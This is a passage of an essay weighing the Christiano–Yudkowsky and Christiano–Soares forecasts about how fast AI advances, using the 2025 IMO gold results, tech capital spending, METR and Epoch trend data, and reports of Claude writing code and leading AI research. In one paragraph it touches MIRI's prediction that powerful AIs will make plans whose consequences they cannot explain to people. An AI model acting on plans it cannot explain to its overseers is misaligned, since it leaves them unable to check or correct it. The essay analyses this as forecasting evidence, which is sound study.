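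Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on the bet. If an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Yudkowsky would get one bit of "epistemic credit", because he had thought it twice as likely as Christiano had. A reader commenting on Christiano's post about the bet, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, imagined that each man began with 1,000 units of play money. At odds halfway between their forecasts, a gold would leave Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667. Without a gold, Yudkowsky would lose only 45. Both men expected no gold, and another reader pointed out that the bet would have been more revealing if Yudkowsky had thought one more likely than not.

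In July 2024 a DeepMind system finished one point short of a gold medal, though it took up to three days on some problems. On 19 July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that one of the company's models had reached gold-level performance (quoted in Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The model solved five of the six problems under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. OpenAI arranged its own grading, but two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for one of its models, graded by the contest's coordinators. Yudkowsky had won, but neither model solved problem 6, the hardest, so Christiano had been right to think this less likely than gold.

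Christiano had written in advance that losing the bet would be significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. By the terms of the bet, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on this kind of question. That is only one bit of evidence, and Yudkowsky's forecast was also wrong, though less so than Christiano's.

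The result is also weak evidence on whether progress comes in jumps. Christiano had always allowed for leaps in neglected fields, and few people worked on proving theorems by machine in 2022. This defense is weakened by Wei's emphasis that OpenAI had not used a method made for mathematics, since general language models were the most crowded field in AI. On the other hand, a score one point short of gold the year before fits gradual progress. GPT-4 had scored near the middle of the field on a contest for American high-school students in March 2023, so the climb from there to gold took a little over two years, and both men had expected it to take years rather than decades.

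### Whether each advance counts against MIRI

In 2022 Christiano made a similar complaint to Nate Soares, in comments on Soares's post about self-improving AI. He argued that language models made some of Yudkowsky's old remarks look too pessimistic. For example, Yudkowsky had called it "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people well enough to stay both clever and good. Christiano thought language models were on course to do useful work and broadly agree with people about what one ought to do, well before they became dangerous.

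Soares answered that his view did not look much worse to him yet. He said the old warnings were about much harder tasks. He doubted that language models would ever fully automate engineering, so a model that got a little further without doing so did not count heavily against his view. He added that he lost a few points to Christiano each day that language models did not hit their limit, since for all he knew they could have hit it that day.

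MIRI predicted that powerful AIs would make plans whose consequences they could not explain. Christiano replied that if finding this property in existing AIs would be evidence for MIRI's view, its absence must be evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how confident MIRI was that weak AIs would lack the property. If MIRI's view gave that a 90% chance and Christiano's gave it 99%, each independent case of an AI lacking it would raise the odds in favour of Christiano's view by a tenth, and seven cases would roughly double them. Soares's reply is fair only if he was confident beforehand that weak AIs would lack the property. He said that his models made no tight predictions about the details of what comes before the end, so he may not have been.

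Soares did make one specific forecast, saying he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter without human help. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. People still direct and check that work, so his forecast has not clearly failed, but coding assistants have come much closer to working without human help, and their improvement has been fairly steady.

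### The forecasts against the record

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky also made some rougher guesses that could be checked later. Christiano imagined Google spending $100 billion to train one model, and about $10 trillion going into the whole effort to build transformative AI. Yudkowsky said that spending above $50 billion on particular projects would begin to suggest that the world was more like Christiano's. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That pays for many models and a lot of ordinary computing, but it is much closer to what Christiano described.

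Christiano's predictions about income were less accurate. He guessed that the business of models like Codex would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would have put it below $160 million in 2025, after four doublings. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its coding program alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on this, Yudkowsky took the side that the income would look jumpier. Christiano also expected Nvidia to lose its huge markup on AI chips, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since reached $96 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026).

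Two measures created since 2021 bear more directly on the disagreement. The research group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, almost six doublings in 29 months. This length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024, though METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

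Both series climb steadily, with no single model far above the trend, as Christiano expected. But both began rising faster in 2024, around when developers started training models to reason in writing. Cotra had said in 2021 that upward breaks in benchmark trends should count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even if he would not bet on any particular one. These breaks are only mild evidence for it, because the slope changed without a sudden jump. METR's series also can't track the newest models, because METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

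World output has kept growing at about 3% a year. That fits Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would barely affect output before the world ended. It fits Christiano's view only if the four-year doubling of output he predicted is still to come.

Christiano cared most about whether AI would take over AI research gradually. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. If they are roughly right, people have had time to watch the handover begin, as Christiano predicted, but the rise took six months, and he had expected the process to start years before AI could run AI research alone.
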